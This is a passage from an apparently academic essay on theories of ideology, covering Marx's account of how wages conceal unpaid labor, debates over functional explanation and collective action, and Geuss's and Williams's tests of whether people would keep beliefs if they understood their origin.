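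The wage hides all this because it is paid as a price for the whole day. Nothing in the pay packet separates the six hours that replaced her wage from the six that did not. Marx compared wage labor with slavery and with the corvée, the forced labor that peasants owed a lord. Under the corvée, peasants worked for themselves at one time and place and for the lord at another, so they could tell the two kinds of work apart. A slave also spends part of the day replacing the cost of his own keep, but all of his labor looks unpaid because he belongs to his master. With wage labor, all of it looks paid. Marx mocked the *Morning Star*, a London free-trade newspaper, for protesting during the American Civil War that slaves in the Confederacy worked for absolutely nothing. He said it should have compared the daily cost of such a slave with that of a free worker in the East End of London.

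A worker can come to believe that her wage covers all her work without anyone lying to her. She supplies something useful, such as spinning or tailoring, and gets money for it, much as she would if she were selling cotton. She is paid after the work is done. Her pay may rise to four shillings or fall to two for the same twelve hours, so every change looks to her like a change in the price of twelve hours' work. Longer days also bring more pay, which seems to confirm that she is selling labor by the hour. Marx answered that hiring a machine for a week also costs more than hiring it for a day, and that this does not show that people pay for the machine's motion rather than for the machine.

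The employer is no better informed. He thinks his profit comes from buying cheap and selling dear, and doesn't see that he would make no profit if he paid for all the labor. Even the economists took the phrase "price of labor" from everyday speech. When they asked what determines this price, they calculated what it costs to keep a laborer, without noticing that this was a different question.

The claim that six hours went unpaid depends on the labor theory of value, which most economists today reject. Elster, a sympathetic critic, argues in *Making Sense of Marx* that Marx's economic theories are largely wrong or irrelevant. If machinery or good management also creates value, nobody can say that exactly six hours went unpaid. Even without that theory, a worker cannot tell from her daily wage how much her work brought in or how she and her employer divided it.

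Wages would look the same to workers whether or not Marx was right that some of their hours are unpaid. If an employer made no profit and passed on all six shillings, his workers would still receive a sum of money for a twelve-hour day and still call it the price of the day's work. The belief therefore has a truth-indifferent origin, and the fact that nearly everybody holds it is no evidence either way about whether employers pay for every hour. Marx needs his theory of value to show that they don't, and someone who rejects that theory can still accept his whole account of how the belief arises.

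### Explaining a belief by its effects

Marx thought that the legal ideas of both workers and capitalists, and all of capitalism's illusions about liberty, rest on the way wages appear. If he was right, the belief plausibly helps to keep the system stable. In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, Rosen separates this claim from a second one that Marxists usually combine with it, that the belief exists because it has this effect. Marx's explanation in his chapter on wages does not depend on the second claim. He attributes the belief to the way employers pay workers, and its convenience for employers could be a by-product. In an example from Buchanan and Levinson, rain gives the trees in a forest the water they need, but we don't have to think that it fell because they needed it. Marx did not call this belief ideology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the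 word appears only a handful of times in *Capital*, where it refers to the activity of people such as political economists.

Many theorists of ideology do make the additional claim. Explanations like this, which explain something by its effects, are called functional explanations, and they are respectable in biology. Giraffes, for example, have long necks because long necks let them reach the leaves of acacia trees. But an effect comes after its cause, so it is puzzling how it could explain the cause.

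G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Réplica a "marxismo funcionalismo y teoría de juegos" de Elster*, shows how to state such explanations without this defect. We can say that the long neck appeared because it *would* enable giraffes to reach the leaves, which was already true beforehand. That giraffes reached the leaves, or that the neck enabled them to, can't explain why it appeared, since neither had happened yet. If E is a type of event and F a type of effect, the explanation relies on a law of roughly the form (E → F) → E, meaning that E occurs when conditions are such that it would bring about F. For wages, the law would be that workers come to believe the wage covers all the work when believing this would keep them at their machines.

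Cohen's own example is property law. A factory owner controls his factory because the law gives him the right to, which looks like a counterexample to Marx's view that the economy explains the law. Cohen answers that a society has the kind of property law it does because that law sustains its economy. He thinks Marxists cannot avoid such explanations, because he sees no other way to reconcile two of their claims. They hold that the economic structure explains the legal and political order, and also that this order stabilizes the economic structure.

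Workers can hold a belief because it keeps them working and still give it up if it proves false. The belief that the factory pays on Saturdays keeps them coming, but it would not last if several Saturdays went by without pay. The belief that the wage covers all the work is harder to correct, because no worker reaches a point in the day when she can see that her pay has run out. Even so, a belief that people hold for its social effects can be true. Rosen imagines people who have no scientific astronomy but believe that the earth circles the sun, because to them the sun stands for their king and the earth for everyone he rules. He counts their belief as a candidate for ideology although they are right about the earth.

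### The missing mechanism

Elster accepts functional explanation in biology but rejects it in social science. According to Buchanan and Levinson, he finds it too easy. A theorist can always think of some function and describe it so vaguely that opposite facts fit it. If workers are content with their wages, their contentment stabilizes the system, and if they grumble, they release their frustration, which also stabilizes it. Elster therefore asks for a mechanism that explains how individuals come to hold the belief and how its usefulness contributes to this. *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* (Kogelmann 2025) quotes his challenge: "Why should the ruling ideas be the ideas of the ruling class?"

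Cohen replies that we can know that one thing explains another without knowing how. A child knows that a match is burning because somebody struck it, though she knows nothing about friction or oxygen. But he admits that while Darwin gave an excellent account of how the usefulness of long necks explains them, nobody has given one for Marx's theory of history, despite his own attempts. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, thinks that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms is a better basis for defending functional explanation than Cohen's appeal to laws.

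Rosen presses the comparison with biology by distinguishing a single organism from a species. An owl eats mice because eating them keeps it alive, and that explanation is enough because an owl is a single organism that maintains itself. A species of giraffe is only a large number of giraffes, and the explanation of their necks depends on which of them bred. If a society is like an owl, it may produce the beliefs it needs. Rosen doesn't dismiss this possibility as unscientific, but he would accept it only if it led to good explanations that other theories couldn't match, and he thinks it unclear whether societies generally do produce the beliefs they need to survive. If a society is more like a species, Marxists need a mechanism that explains its beliefs as natural selection explains the giraffe's neck, and Rosen finds that they have nothing comparable.

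Rosen thinks they often rely instead on an argument that requires no evidence about how beliefs spread. They argue that because capitalist societies are oppressive and their members accept them, the members must have false consciousness, and that it is reasonable to suppose their society produced it. Rosen considers both inferences highly dubious. Baumann, in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, likewise objects that even if a society needs its members to hold certain views to be stable, it doesn't follow that they will hold them.

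Several explanations could still meet Elster's demand. Employers might spread the belief on purpose, beliefs that support the system might outlast their rivals by selection, or the belief's effects might feed back to keep reproducing it.

The appeal to intention goes back to *The German Ideology*, where Marx and Engels wrote that the class that controls material production also controls "the means of mental production". On this view, workers believe what suits their employers because people of the employers' class run the schools, churches and newspapers. Baumann doubts that running these institutions amounts to controlling what people think. He remarks that an absolute ruler has power over his court musicians but does not typically rule them in musical matters.

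Kogelmann adds an economic objection. Suppose rich men own two newspapers, and one already defends the rich. If many readers would prefer a paper that attacks the rich, the owner of the other can make money by printing one, even though his class may be better off without it. Kogelmann concludes that if every paper defends the rich, most readers must already be inclined to agree. This assumes that owners care more about sales than about their class, that no one can force them to defend the rich, and that readers would recognize the rival view as better for them.

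Research on propaganda supports his claim that such an inclination is needed. In one study that Kogelmann describes, parts of Nazi Germany with better radio access became more anti-Semitic only if they had a history of anti-Semitism. In regions without that history, an increase of one standard deviation in radio availability (a measure of how much regions typically differed) was associated with 28% fewer deportations of Jews and 45% fewer letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi propaganda paper. If propaganda mostly strengthens the views people already have, a factory owner could not get his workers to believe in fair wages merely by repeating the idea.

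Kogelmann suggests that the oppressed accept their rulers' ideas because believing them benefits the believer. A worker who really believes that pay reflects merit, for example, may find it easier to think well of herself and to work toward whatever promotion is open to her. Pleasing the powerful isn't enough to explain her belief, because she could please them just as well by pretending.

This could be the start of an explanation by selection. Workers come across many ideas about wages, and those that help the people who hold them may last longer and spread further. But this would not give Marxists the explanation they want, because the belief would spread because it helps the worker, not because it helps capitalism. A belief might help one worker get promoted without preventing strikes, or prevent strikes while making everyone who holds it miserable. To show selection for stability, one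 would need evidence that, for example, factories whose workers think their wages fair lose fewer days to strikes, survive longer than their competitors, and pass the belief on to new workers. Rosen says this kind of evidence is missing.

Feedback fits Marx's example best. Suppose a worker believes that the wage covers all her work, so she doesn't demand a different arrangement. The factory keeps paying by the day, which gives her the same impression the following week and gives it to every new worker as well. If this is what happens, the belief persists partly because of its effects, and no one had to plan it. Feedback would explain why the belief lasts but not how it first arose, which Marx's account of the exchange already explains.

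The weak point in this loop is the step from believing to not demanding. If the worker would have stayed at her machine even without the belief, because she needs the three shillings, then the wage system doesn't depend on her belief, and we can't explain the belief by its support for the system.

### Deceived, or unable to act together

The psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, whom Rosen quotes, said that we need to explain why most hungry people don't steal and most exploited people don't strike, rather than why some do. Heath (2000), in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*, thinks we can explain much of this inaction without supposing that anybody is irrational.

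Suppose a successful strike would be worth 100 shillings to each of a thousand workers, whether or not they took part, and striking costs each participant 20 shillings in lost pay. If they all strike and win, each is 80 shillings better off. But if one more striker raises the chance of success by only one in a thousand, joining is worth about a penny to her and costs her 20 shillings. Each worker therefore does better to stay at work and hope the others win. This is a collective action problem, in which individuals who each act sensibly produce a result that is bad for all of them. The version in which people leave the effort to others is called the free-rider problem.

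*The Explanatory Power of Ideology* (Buchanan 2025) describes a distinct assurance problem, in which a worker would gladly do her share but isn't confident that others will do theirs. Rosen's comparison with hostages held by a lone gunman illustrates this problem. Together they could overpower him, and each may know it, but they can't find a way to act together. Nobody would say they sit still because they accept his authority.

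On Heath's account, a worker may know that her employer takes half of what she produces. We can't infer what she believes from the fact that she goes to work. Heath also sees practical advantages in his approach. Critics who tell people that they are oppressed and irrational insult the people they want to help, and some of those people reject the criticism in response. And if workers are stuck rather than deceived, explaining surplus value won't free them. A strike fund, or some way of promising one another to walk out together, would help them more. As *ideology critique and game theory* reports, Heath and Rosen both conclude that ideology critique is an ineffective way to promote reform.

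Buchanan and Levinson reply that people face a collective action problem only once they are considering action. Someone who has never thought of revolt as an option does not weigh its costs, and her ideology may be the reason she has never thought of it. Buchanan describes three ways ideology can have this effect. People may think the social order is natural, as supporters of a caste system do. They may not see that it wrongs them, for instance because they think the poor are poor for lack of self-discipline. Or they may think themselves too weak to change it. Marx's worker is an example of the second. If she thinks her employer has paid for all twelve hours, she sees no unpaid hours to strike over.

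Heath could answer that the worker would have decided against a strike even if she had thought of it. Buchanan and Levinson consider this irrelevant, because the question is why she didn't in fact strike, and she didn't because it never occurred to her. They are right about her inaction, but their reply does less to support the functional claim, which requires the belief to make a difference to whether the system survives. The belief could be what keeps her from considering a strike, yet the factory would have kept running without it if she would have decided against striking anyway.

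Ideology can also help a group overcome its collective action problem. Buchanan says that moral commitments may lead people not to calculate costs and benefits at all, or to act without waiting for assurance that others will. He borrows an example from the French theorist Georges Sorel, in which a soldier in the revolutionary army dies smiling as his comrades tread on his body to get through a breach in the enemy's defenses. The soldier does not ask whether his own contribution will make the difference. If a group's members overcome their collective action problem because they come to see the existing order as an outrage, then their earlier beliefs about it may have mattered after all.

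Buchanan also draws on the behavior of revolutionaries, who work hard to persuade people that inequality isn't natural and that their position is not their own fault. They even commit minor acts of violence to show the oppressed that they have some power. This shows that revolutionaries think beliefs hold people back, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs actually do, because revolutionaries can misjudge their audience. An attack on a police station may also show potential rebels that others are ready to join them, which would help with the assurance problem even if beliefs weren't holding people back.

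*Ideology vs. Collective Action* argues that attempts to settle the debate in general have failed, and that we should decide case by case. In a factory, we might look at what workers say when no foreman can hear them, and at what they do when acting together becomes easier. If they complain bitterly in private and walk out as soon as there is a strike fund, they were not deceived about their wages. If they show no interest in the fund because they think the wage is fair, Buchanan and Levinson have the better explanation. Both explanations could be true of different workers in the same factory.

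### Do people defend a system that disadvantages them?

Kogelmann was at first skeptical that false consciousness explains why oppression lasts. Work in social psychology convinced him that disadvantaged people hold beliefs that seem contrary to their interests, at least in some cases. The psychologist John Jost and his colleagues have proposed system justification theory to explain why they hold these beliefs.

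According to this theory, people have a basic psychological need to see the society they live in as fair. Political elites and others who want support develop and spread ideologies, and everyone else adopts, mostly without being aware of it, whichever ones best meet this and their other psychological needs. How people deal with risk, uncertainty and the thought of death also predicts which ideology they adopt. If the theory is right, the disadvantaged are already inclined to accept ideas that favor the rich, which is what Kogelmann found missing from the story about newspapers. A belief could also spread just because it makes the people who hold it feel better about where they live, even if it is not good for capitalism.

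Buchanan and Levinson doubt that the desire to *think* one's society just is as basic as Jost and his colleagues take it to be. They ask why it should be stronger than the desire to live in a just society. Jost and his colleagues suggest that people feel intolerable anxiety if they can't see their society as just, but Buchanan and Levinson find this suggestion underdeveloped and short of evidence. Even if it is correct, they add, someone disturbed by injustice could try to reduce it, and the theory does not explain why people would typically deny it instead. The theory does allow other motives to be stronger, so it is compatible with the existence of rebels, but this makes it harder to test unless psychologists can predict which motive will be strongest.

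Social dominance theory, a related account of how groups form hierarchies, describes ideologies as "legitimizing myths" that lead people to support existing institutions. There is some evidence that people give more support to institutions that distribute goods in line with their ideology. People also differ in how much they like hierarchy, and those who like it more tend to support institutions that maintain it. Liking for hierarchy is only moderately correlated with conservatism, and some people on the left score high on it.

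More importantly for Marx's worker, the theory assumes that people of high status favor their own group while people of low status favor the group above them. If this were generally true, we would expect workers to side with employers. According to Buchanan and Levinson, critics have argued that the assumption conflicts with well-confirmed results in social science, especially those on people's motives to dominate. So the fact that some disadvantaged people defend the system doesn't show that disadvantaged people generally do.

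Suppose a survey finds that most low-paid workers think their pay is fair. This would not show that they think so because they need to see the system as fair. System justification theory predicts the finding, but so do Marx's account of the pay packet and the hypothesis that workers learned the belief at school. Some workers may also have good reasons for their answer. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary one cause while keeping the others fixed, for example by making some workers anxious about whether their society is fair and seeing whether they then defend their wages more than other workers do. An effect would support the proposed motive, but it would not show that the motive keeps capitalism stable. For that, the workers' belief would also have to affect what they do, and in Heath's example the worker stays at her machine whatever she believes.

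If a worker learned that she thinks her wage is fair only because the alternative is too upsetting, she would have some reason to doubt that belief. Rosen denies that this reasoning commits the genetic fallacy, provided that neither logic nor evidence settles the question independently. He says you should distrust a belief if your only reason for holding it is that it cheers you up. Her doubt would not show that the wage is unfair. To judge that, she would need to know what the factory earns from her work, what else it has to pay for, and what would count as a fair division.

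## Consent to a ruler: what people would give up if they knew why they believed

In a small kingdom, children learn at school and from the priest on Sundays that God chose the royal family to rule, and that the king's rule is therefore just. The crown pays the teachers and appoints the bishops. A farmer who grew up with these lessons pays a third of his harvest in taxes. He grumbles about the amount, but he thinks the king has a right to it and brings up his children to think so too.

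The king can point to thousands of subjects like the farmer and say that he rules by consent. A critic may doubt that this consent is worth much. But if she appeals to democracy, the farmer can answer that he doesn't share that ideal, and if she tells him who paid his teachers, he can say that they may still have taught him the truth. The Frankfurt School wanted a criticism that he would have to accept by his own standards. Geuss and the English philosopher Bernard Williams developed versions of it in which the critic asks whether the farmer would keep his belief if he knew how he had come to hold it.

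### From Horkheimer to Habermas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), Marx had expected workers in advanced capitalist countries to revolt. But by the 1930s German workers showed little sign of wanting a revolution, and in the economic crisis they turned to fascism. To explain this, the Frankfurt School added Freud's psychology to Marx's economics and studied families and popular culture as well as factories. Erich Fromm, one of its members, wrote in 1936 of "the pleasure of obedience". If the farmer enjoys looking up to a king, economics alone will not explain his loyalty.

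Max Horkheimer, who directed the school's institute, set out its method in a 1937 essay, "Traditional and Critical Theory". A traditional theorist takes the existing social order as given and tries to describe it or find its laws. In our kingdom, he might count the loyal subjects and discover that loyalty rises with years of schooling. Horkheimer did not object to such research, but he thought traditional theorists overlooked their own place in the society they studied. If a royal minister reads the finding and builds more schools, the research helps produce the loyalty it measures. A critical theorist takes this into account, and she wants her work to help people free themselves from domination.

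Horkheimer described the goal as the "abolition of social injustice", but that phrase does not settle a disagreement between the critic and a farmer who thinks the king is just. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's second generation, tried to supply a standard that would. He took over Horkheimer's chair in Frankfurt in 1964 and died on 14 March 2026, aged 96 (Verovšek 2026, *Habermas’s Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy*). He theorized about public argument and also took part in it. Pensky (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, dates his first notable newspaper essay to 1953 and his last to November 2025.

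Habermas called his standard the ideal speech situation. The historian Quentin Skinner explained it in 1982 when he reviewed Geuss's book for The New York Review of Books. Habermas held that people can rationally form beliefs about which institutions are legitimate only in absolutely free and unlimited debate, where nothing constrains them except "the peculiar force of the better argument". Skinner sees this as a new version of the social contract. Locke and Rousseau asked whether free and equal people would have set up a government, and Habermas asked whether they would agree to it after a free discussion.

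The king's rule is legitimate if the farmer, the bishop and the tax collector would all agree to have a king at a meeting where each could speak for as long as he liked and nobody could lose a farm or a pulpit for what he said. Habermas went further and explained truth in the same way. In Geuss's paraphrase, a true statement is one that everyone would agree on if they could discuss all of human experience, without coercion, for an indefinite time. Habermas also thought that anyone who speaks rationally already presupposes this standard, so the farmer is committed to it whether he knows it or not.

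### Geuss's reconstruction

The kingdom has never held such a meeting. It doesn't obviously follow that anything about the farmer's belief is false, and Skinner, following Geuss, finds that two of Habermas's arguments for this conclusion fail.

Habermas sometimes seems to argue that beliefs which preserve coercive arrangements must give a false picture of society. Skinner replies that beliefs can protect an injustice by drawing attention away from it, and suggests that someone might describe the British monarchy this way. People who follow royal weddings may never ask who owns the land, though everything they believe about the weddings is true. Elsewhere, Habermas argues that a dominant class can suppress rival views and make its own interest look like everybody's. Geuss answers that the belief is then flawed because it mistakes a class interest for the general interest. Its origin in that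 class is at best a sign that it may contain this mistake.

Geuss found a better argument in Habermas, based on the idea that a belief can be "reflectively unacceptable" to the people who hold it. Applied to the farmer, it runs as follows:

1. The farmer believes that the king's rule is just.
2. He also has standards, though he may never have put them into words, for how people should come by such a belief. For example, he thinks that nobody should have to accept another man's right to command him because of a threat.
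3. He came by his own belief in a way that violates these standards. When he was seven, the teacher beat a boy who asked what the king had done to earn his crown, and nobody in the village has discussed the question since.
4. He doesn't see it that way. He supposes that he learned about the king as he learned about the seasons, from people who knew.
5. If he understood what had happened, he would conclude that he had no good reason for the belief, and he would give it up.

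If all five steps are true, the farmer's belief is ideological. The question in the fifth step and Habermas's requirement that people be free to discuss the matter together form what we can call the reflective test. On Skinner's reading, the farmer is wrong first about how he acquired his view of the king, and consequently wrong to believe that it is a suitable view to hold. This is close to what Engels meant by false consciousness. The king's rule may still be just, in the same way that one of Freud's illusions may come true.

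Habermas and Geuss can disagree about the second step. Habermas thought everybody shares the standard of free debate, but the critic of the kingdom needs only the weaker claim that this farmer has some standard his schooling violated.

### The reply to the charge of fallacy

In the chapter that Eagleton reprints, Geuss compares ideologies with good habits that people have for bad motives, to explain why the genetic fallacy might not apply to ideologies as it does to scientific statements. Suppose a farmer helps a widow with her harvest every year, then realizes that he does it only so that the village will admire him. He may lose some of his enthusiasm, or even stop. Either way, he can see that helping her was right despite his bad motive, because she needed the help and still does.

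People who hold an ideology, in Geuss's sense, have no such good reason for it. They accept it from motives that they *could not* acknowledge. If they had to admit to these motives, they would be less inclined to go on believing and would also see that there was no reason to. So the critic claims that the farmer keeps his belief only because he doesn't know its origin, and that he would find no reason to keep it once he knew. She doesn't infer from the belief's origin that the king's rule is unjust. Her claim is about the farmer's reasons, and it could be correct even if God did choose the king.

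Geuss was cautious about this argument. He wondered whether people really hold any beliefs only from a motive they cannot acknowledge, and what "cannot" means here. He also wondered whether the argument extends from motives to other origins. The kingdom illustrates this last doubt, because the farmer believed what he learned at school and may have no hidden motive.

The argument seems to extend to a subject who was taught that God chose the king, because his schooling is also his evidence. His only reason for believing this has been that his teachers said so and he assumed they knew. When a belief rests on somebody's word, we can judge how good the evidence is by finding out why that person said it. A physicist's theorem is different because other people can check the proof, however she arrived at it.

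### Williams's test

Williams (2005) argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and trust, and that rulers who do this by terrorizing people have become part of the problem. The ancient Spartans openly treated the Helots, a people they had enslaved, as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them each time they took office. The Spartans claimed no authority over the Helots, so they owed them no justification. A king who tells his subjects that it would be *wrong* to resist him claims more than the power to defeat them. Williams concludes that the king owes each of them a justification, which his power alone cannot provide.

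The king's schools do give the farmer a justification for the king's power. But Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. A king who uses the schools to create the farmer's consent, and then cites that consent, is using his power to justify itself.

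Williams (2002) says in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness*, that the difficulty is to decide what "produced by" means. The king's law also forced the farmer to go to school and learn long division, and nobody thinks this discredits long division. Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". He also doubts that we can separate the force of good reasons from the power of the person who offers them, as Habermas's ideal requires. Persuasion is a kind of power even when the argument is good. He therefore proposes asking a belief's holders whether they would give it up if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

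Williams then imagines how people might come to that understanding. The farmer at first believes that the system is just. He reflects that he believes this only because he was trained to by instructors who belong to the more powerful party. Next he notices that their authority depends on what they teach. The bishop can speak with authority about the king's right to rule only if the king had the right to appoint him. The farmer looks for some other reason to trust the bishop on this subject and finds none. He can, however, fully explain why the bishop believes in his own authority, since the bishop lives well by it and an earlier bishop taught him the same. This explanation would hold whether or not the king's rule was just, so the teaching has a truth-indifferent origin, even if the bishop is entirely sincere.

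The farmer would still believe in long division after the same reflection. His teacher had no obvious reason to teach it unless it worked. The teacher also showed him how to check an answer by multiplying, but nobody showed him how to check whether God had chosen the king.

Williams's question is close to Geuss's, and Prinz and Rossi (2017), in *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*, trace it to Geuss's idea of reflective unacceptability. But Williams gives up the ideal discussion, and with it the assumption that all rational speakers share one standard. Also, Geuss asks whether something is wrong with the farmer's belief, whereas Williams mainly asks whether the king may rely on it.

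Geuss's test and Williams's principle can give different results. Suppose that wandering preachers, with no pay or encouragement from the crown, frightened the farmer's village into believing in the king by threatening doubters with hell. The farmer might well drop the belief on learning this, so it would fail Geuss's test. Williams's principle, taken by itself, would not apply, because the king's power did not produce the belief. Now suppose that the king's schools did produce it, and that the farmer learns everything about them and still believes, for reasons of his own. His belief passes Geuss's test. Whether his acceptance counts for Williams depends on whether we say that the schools still produce it or that his new reasons do. Williams's question about what people would give up suggests the second answer.

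### Two objections to Williams's principle

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that a ruler's power can lead people to accept his rule without dominating them. Subjects may accept a state's justification because the power it uses against a third party matters to their identity. In our kingdom, the farmer's cousin lives near the border and is proud that the king keeps the mountain tribes down. The king coerces the tribes and not the cousin, but the cousin would not accept the king's rule without that coercion, so under the principle his acceptance does not count. Aytac thinks this is the wrong result for a theory of state legitimacy, and would revise the principle to exclude only acceptance that comes from domination, including its subtle forms.

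A defender of Williams could answer that the cousin's pride is still a poor reason to think that the king may tax *him*. Aytac is right that this doesn't show the cousin is a victim of domination. But the cousin's acceptance is very little evidence that the king's justification is any good.

Prinz and Rossi have a more general objection. They suspect that Williams's argument depends on a moral premise rather than on the origin of the subjects' belief. Williams says that the disadvantaged have an interest in "not being in the power of another". If the king's rule is wrong because it violates that freedom, it would be wrong however his subjects came to accept it, and the history of the schools only helps us notice the violation. A loyal subject who puts order above freedom can then reject the whole criticism.

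Prinz and Rossi think the appeal of the principle doesn't depend on that premise. We don't let authors referee their own papers because their judgment of their own work is likely to be biased, and we can have this rule without knowing that an author is dishonest or that her paper is bad. In the same way, we have reason not to let rulers set the standards by which people judge their rule. Aytac and Rossi later developed this idea into a causal criterion of their own. The likely bias gives the farmer a reason to get a second opinion about the king, though that opinion could still favor the king.

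### People who know and still believe

If you ask the farmer why he believes in the king, he may say that he learned it at school, see nothing odd in that, and keep his belief. Williams's account allows for this. Almost everybody in such a society, he says, realizes in some way that their instructors taught them to think the system just, but they have not yet noticed that the instructors' authority depends on the system being just. So the farmer may know where his belief came from without properly understanding its origin.

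Critics can easily abuse this reply. If they say that anyone who still believes has not understood properly, no belief in a king could pass. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* quotes Geuss as saying that a theory that is supposed to give us knowledge must be capable of being true or false, and that we would like to know what would count against it. Critics should therefore say beforehand what the farmer needs to learn, such as who wrote the schoolbooks, what happened to teachers who refused to use them, and how the bishops could have known what God wanted.

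Perhaps he learns all this and gives up the story about God, but answers that the country has had eighty years of peace under this dynasty while the republic next door has had two civil wars. If he didn't get that history from the same schoolbooks, his reason for endorsing the king's rule no longer depends on his teachers. The critic can still argue with him about whether peace is enough, but she should stop calling his belief ideological.

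A farmer whose standards come from the same source as his belief is a harder case. The church taught him that God chose the king and that doubting the church is a sin. When he judges the first lesson by the second, he finds nothing wrong with it. Williams recognizes the problem. Almost any belief will pass the test if we let people use all their current beliefs to judge it. If we use an outsider's standards instead, the belief may fail, but that shows only that the outsider disagrees.

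Williams proposes that we start from people's current beliefs and imagine them criticizing these step by step. This is promising because a lifetime of schooling rarely leaves people with only one standard. The farmer checks the miller's scales before letting him weigh the grain. He learned this from his father, and the church approves of it. When he asks why the bishop should judge the bishop's own authority, he is applying to the church a rule he already uses at the mill. Williams adds that outside influence often starts this process in a previously closed society. The farmer might begin to wonder after meeting a trader from a country with no king.

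Even so, the farmer's conclusion may depend on where he starts. He may come to doubt the bishop if he begins with the miller's scales, but if he begins with the belief that doubt is sinful, he may decide that comparing a bishop to a miller is a temptation he should resist. Williams doesn't show that he would reach the same conclusion from every starting point. The critic could reply that the farmer ought to examine the rule against asking questions too, but he will agree only if he already gives some weight to asking them.

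Rulers can also leave people unable to reflect on the system they live under. Williams mentions Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the managers condition and drug the population so thoroughly that nobody wonders whether the system is just. He thinks his principle condemns these managers, but that "false consciousness" is the wrong term for what they do, because their victims have so little consciousness of the matter.

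### A discussion that nobody can hold

Nobody can hold the ideal discussion, and Geuss doubts that we know how it would end. Skinner reports that Geuss asks whether Habermas would include Egyptians from before the pharaohs, ninth-century French serfs and early twentieth-century Yanomamö tribesmen, all on the same terms. They might not agree with us, or with one another, about what counts as coercion. A serf, for example, might think a priest's warning about hell was a kindness. Geuss calls Habermas's argument "a transcendental deduction of a series of non-facts", meaning that Habermas tries to prove, from what all speech presupposes, how a conversation that never takes place would turn out.

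Williams has a related objection. The discussion is supposed to be free of illegitimate power, but he sees no reason to think we could say in general which power is illegitimate before the discussion starts. The farmer and the bishop might need to have the discussion to find out.

In 2019 Geuss returned to the subject in an essay for Verso's *The last nineteenth century German philosopher*. He granted that we all make assumptions when we speak to one another, and that we very much want to hold other people to our ideals. But he objected that Habermas claimed to derive commitments that bind everyone and override other considerations. A defender of Habermas replied in *The Point* that there is some bad faith in giving reasons against the power of reasoning, but conceded that this reply has limited force.

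A better defense is that Habermas never meant the discussion to be an actual event. We can use an ideal to compare real conversations even if none of them reaches it. A village meeting at which the bishop may not speak first, and where nobody can be evicted for his opinions, is freer than a Sunday church service. The critic doesn't need to know what the serfs and the Egyptians would say to see this. But with this more modest standard, she can no longer promise that everyone would reach the same answer.

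The critic also has to predict what the farmer would think, and social scientists have complained that this amounts to telling people what is good for them. Geuss answers, in Skinner's summary, that there is nothing wrong with thinking another person may see our interests better than we do. Someone who wants to drink gin all day may be acting against his own interests, and patients regularly ask doctors for this kind of advice. The reflective test also leaves the verdict to the farmer. But until somebody tells him the facts, the critic has to guess his verdict, and she may guess the one that suits her.

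She could look for evidence. Suppose the king opens the royal archives, a hundred villagers read how his officials wrote the schoolbooks, and sixty of them stop believing in his right to rule. They may have stopped because the archives embarrassed the king, as any scandal might have. To check this, she could compare them with an otherwise similar village that heard only about the king's gambling debts. If twenty out of a hundred stopped believing there, learning about the schoolbooks probably made the difference for about forty people in the first village.

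The villagers who still believe raise a further problem. Skinner points out that an institution may go against my real interests and still serve those of other citizens, who can support it without any false consciousness. The royal baker, for example, has good reason to want a king. The reflective test may therefore give different results for the farmer and the baker, even though they learned the same sentence at the same school. A critic claims more than she knows if she calls the belief ideological without saying for whom.

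### When giving up a belief is a mistake

The king's schools also taught the villagers to boil water from the river. When the villagers find out that the crown added this lesson to sell more firewood from the royal forests, they stop boiling their water in anger, and half the village falls ill. They gave up a true belief when they learned how they had come to hold it.

People might overreact on learning the origin of a belief, so it isn't enough to ask what they *would* do. As Geuss's remarks about good habits suggest, someone who gives up a good habit in disgust at his motives abandons something he still has reason to do. The critic should ask whether the villagers would be *right*, by their own standards, to give up their belief once they had looked for other support. They would soon have found support for the belief about the water, since families that don't boil it get sick more often.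 Williams's conclusion likewise depends on people discovering that somebody's power is the *sole* reason they accept a moral claim, and that the claim serves that person's interest.

This correction makes the test more plausible, but it also makes the belief's origin less important. The farmer should give up his belief if he has no good reason for it, and its history matters because it removes the only reason he thought he had. If he had found another good reason, the history would not discredit his belief.

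Williams thinks that the farmer, having lost his reason to think the system just, will see that it is *unjust*, rather than merely suspend judgment as he might about the water. This seems like a leap, since having no reason to believe that something is just is different from having a reason to believe that it is unjust. Williams can reply that the farmer is still handing over a third of his harvest. The king has power over him and the official justification for it has collapsed, so what remains looks like plain coercion. The coercion becomes more obvious if the king now sends soldiers to collect the grain.

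The defense assumes that a ruler has to justify ruling, but a subject doesn't have to justify objecting. The farmer may well accept that. The defense also allows the king to offer a better justification, such as the eighty years of peace. Williams says only that the arrangement is unjust *pro tanto*, meaning as far as this consideration goes.

Giving up the belief may not free the farmer either. Habermas compared critical theory to psychoanalysis, in which patients are supposed to overcome a repression by understanding it. Skinner objects that a patient is struggling with himself, while the farmer also faces an institution that may last long after everybody has stopped believing in it. Each villager may keep paying because he expects the others to, as in Heath's explanation of why workers don't strike.

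Some royalists may think it would be better if the farmer never found out. Williams rejects their view, but says reasonable people can believe that no ambitious society could hold together if its members fully understood what they were doing. A royalist who believes this can agree with everything the critic says about the schools and still ask her to keep it to herself, for the sake of peace. But he is then defending the king by pointing to the good effects of the deception, and he can no longer appeal to the farmer's consent.

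## Racial and gender stereotypes: beliefs that a society makes true

Suppose the partners of a law firm think that women are submissive. They assign research to the new women lawyers and send the new men to argue with the other side. They call women difficult for contradicting a partner but reward men who do so with their own clients. The women notice this and learn to keep quiet. Some come to believe the stereotype, as system justification theory would predict. Ten years later, a consultant finds that 70 of the firm's 100 women usually back down in an argument, compared with 30 of its 100 men.

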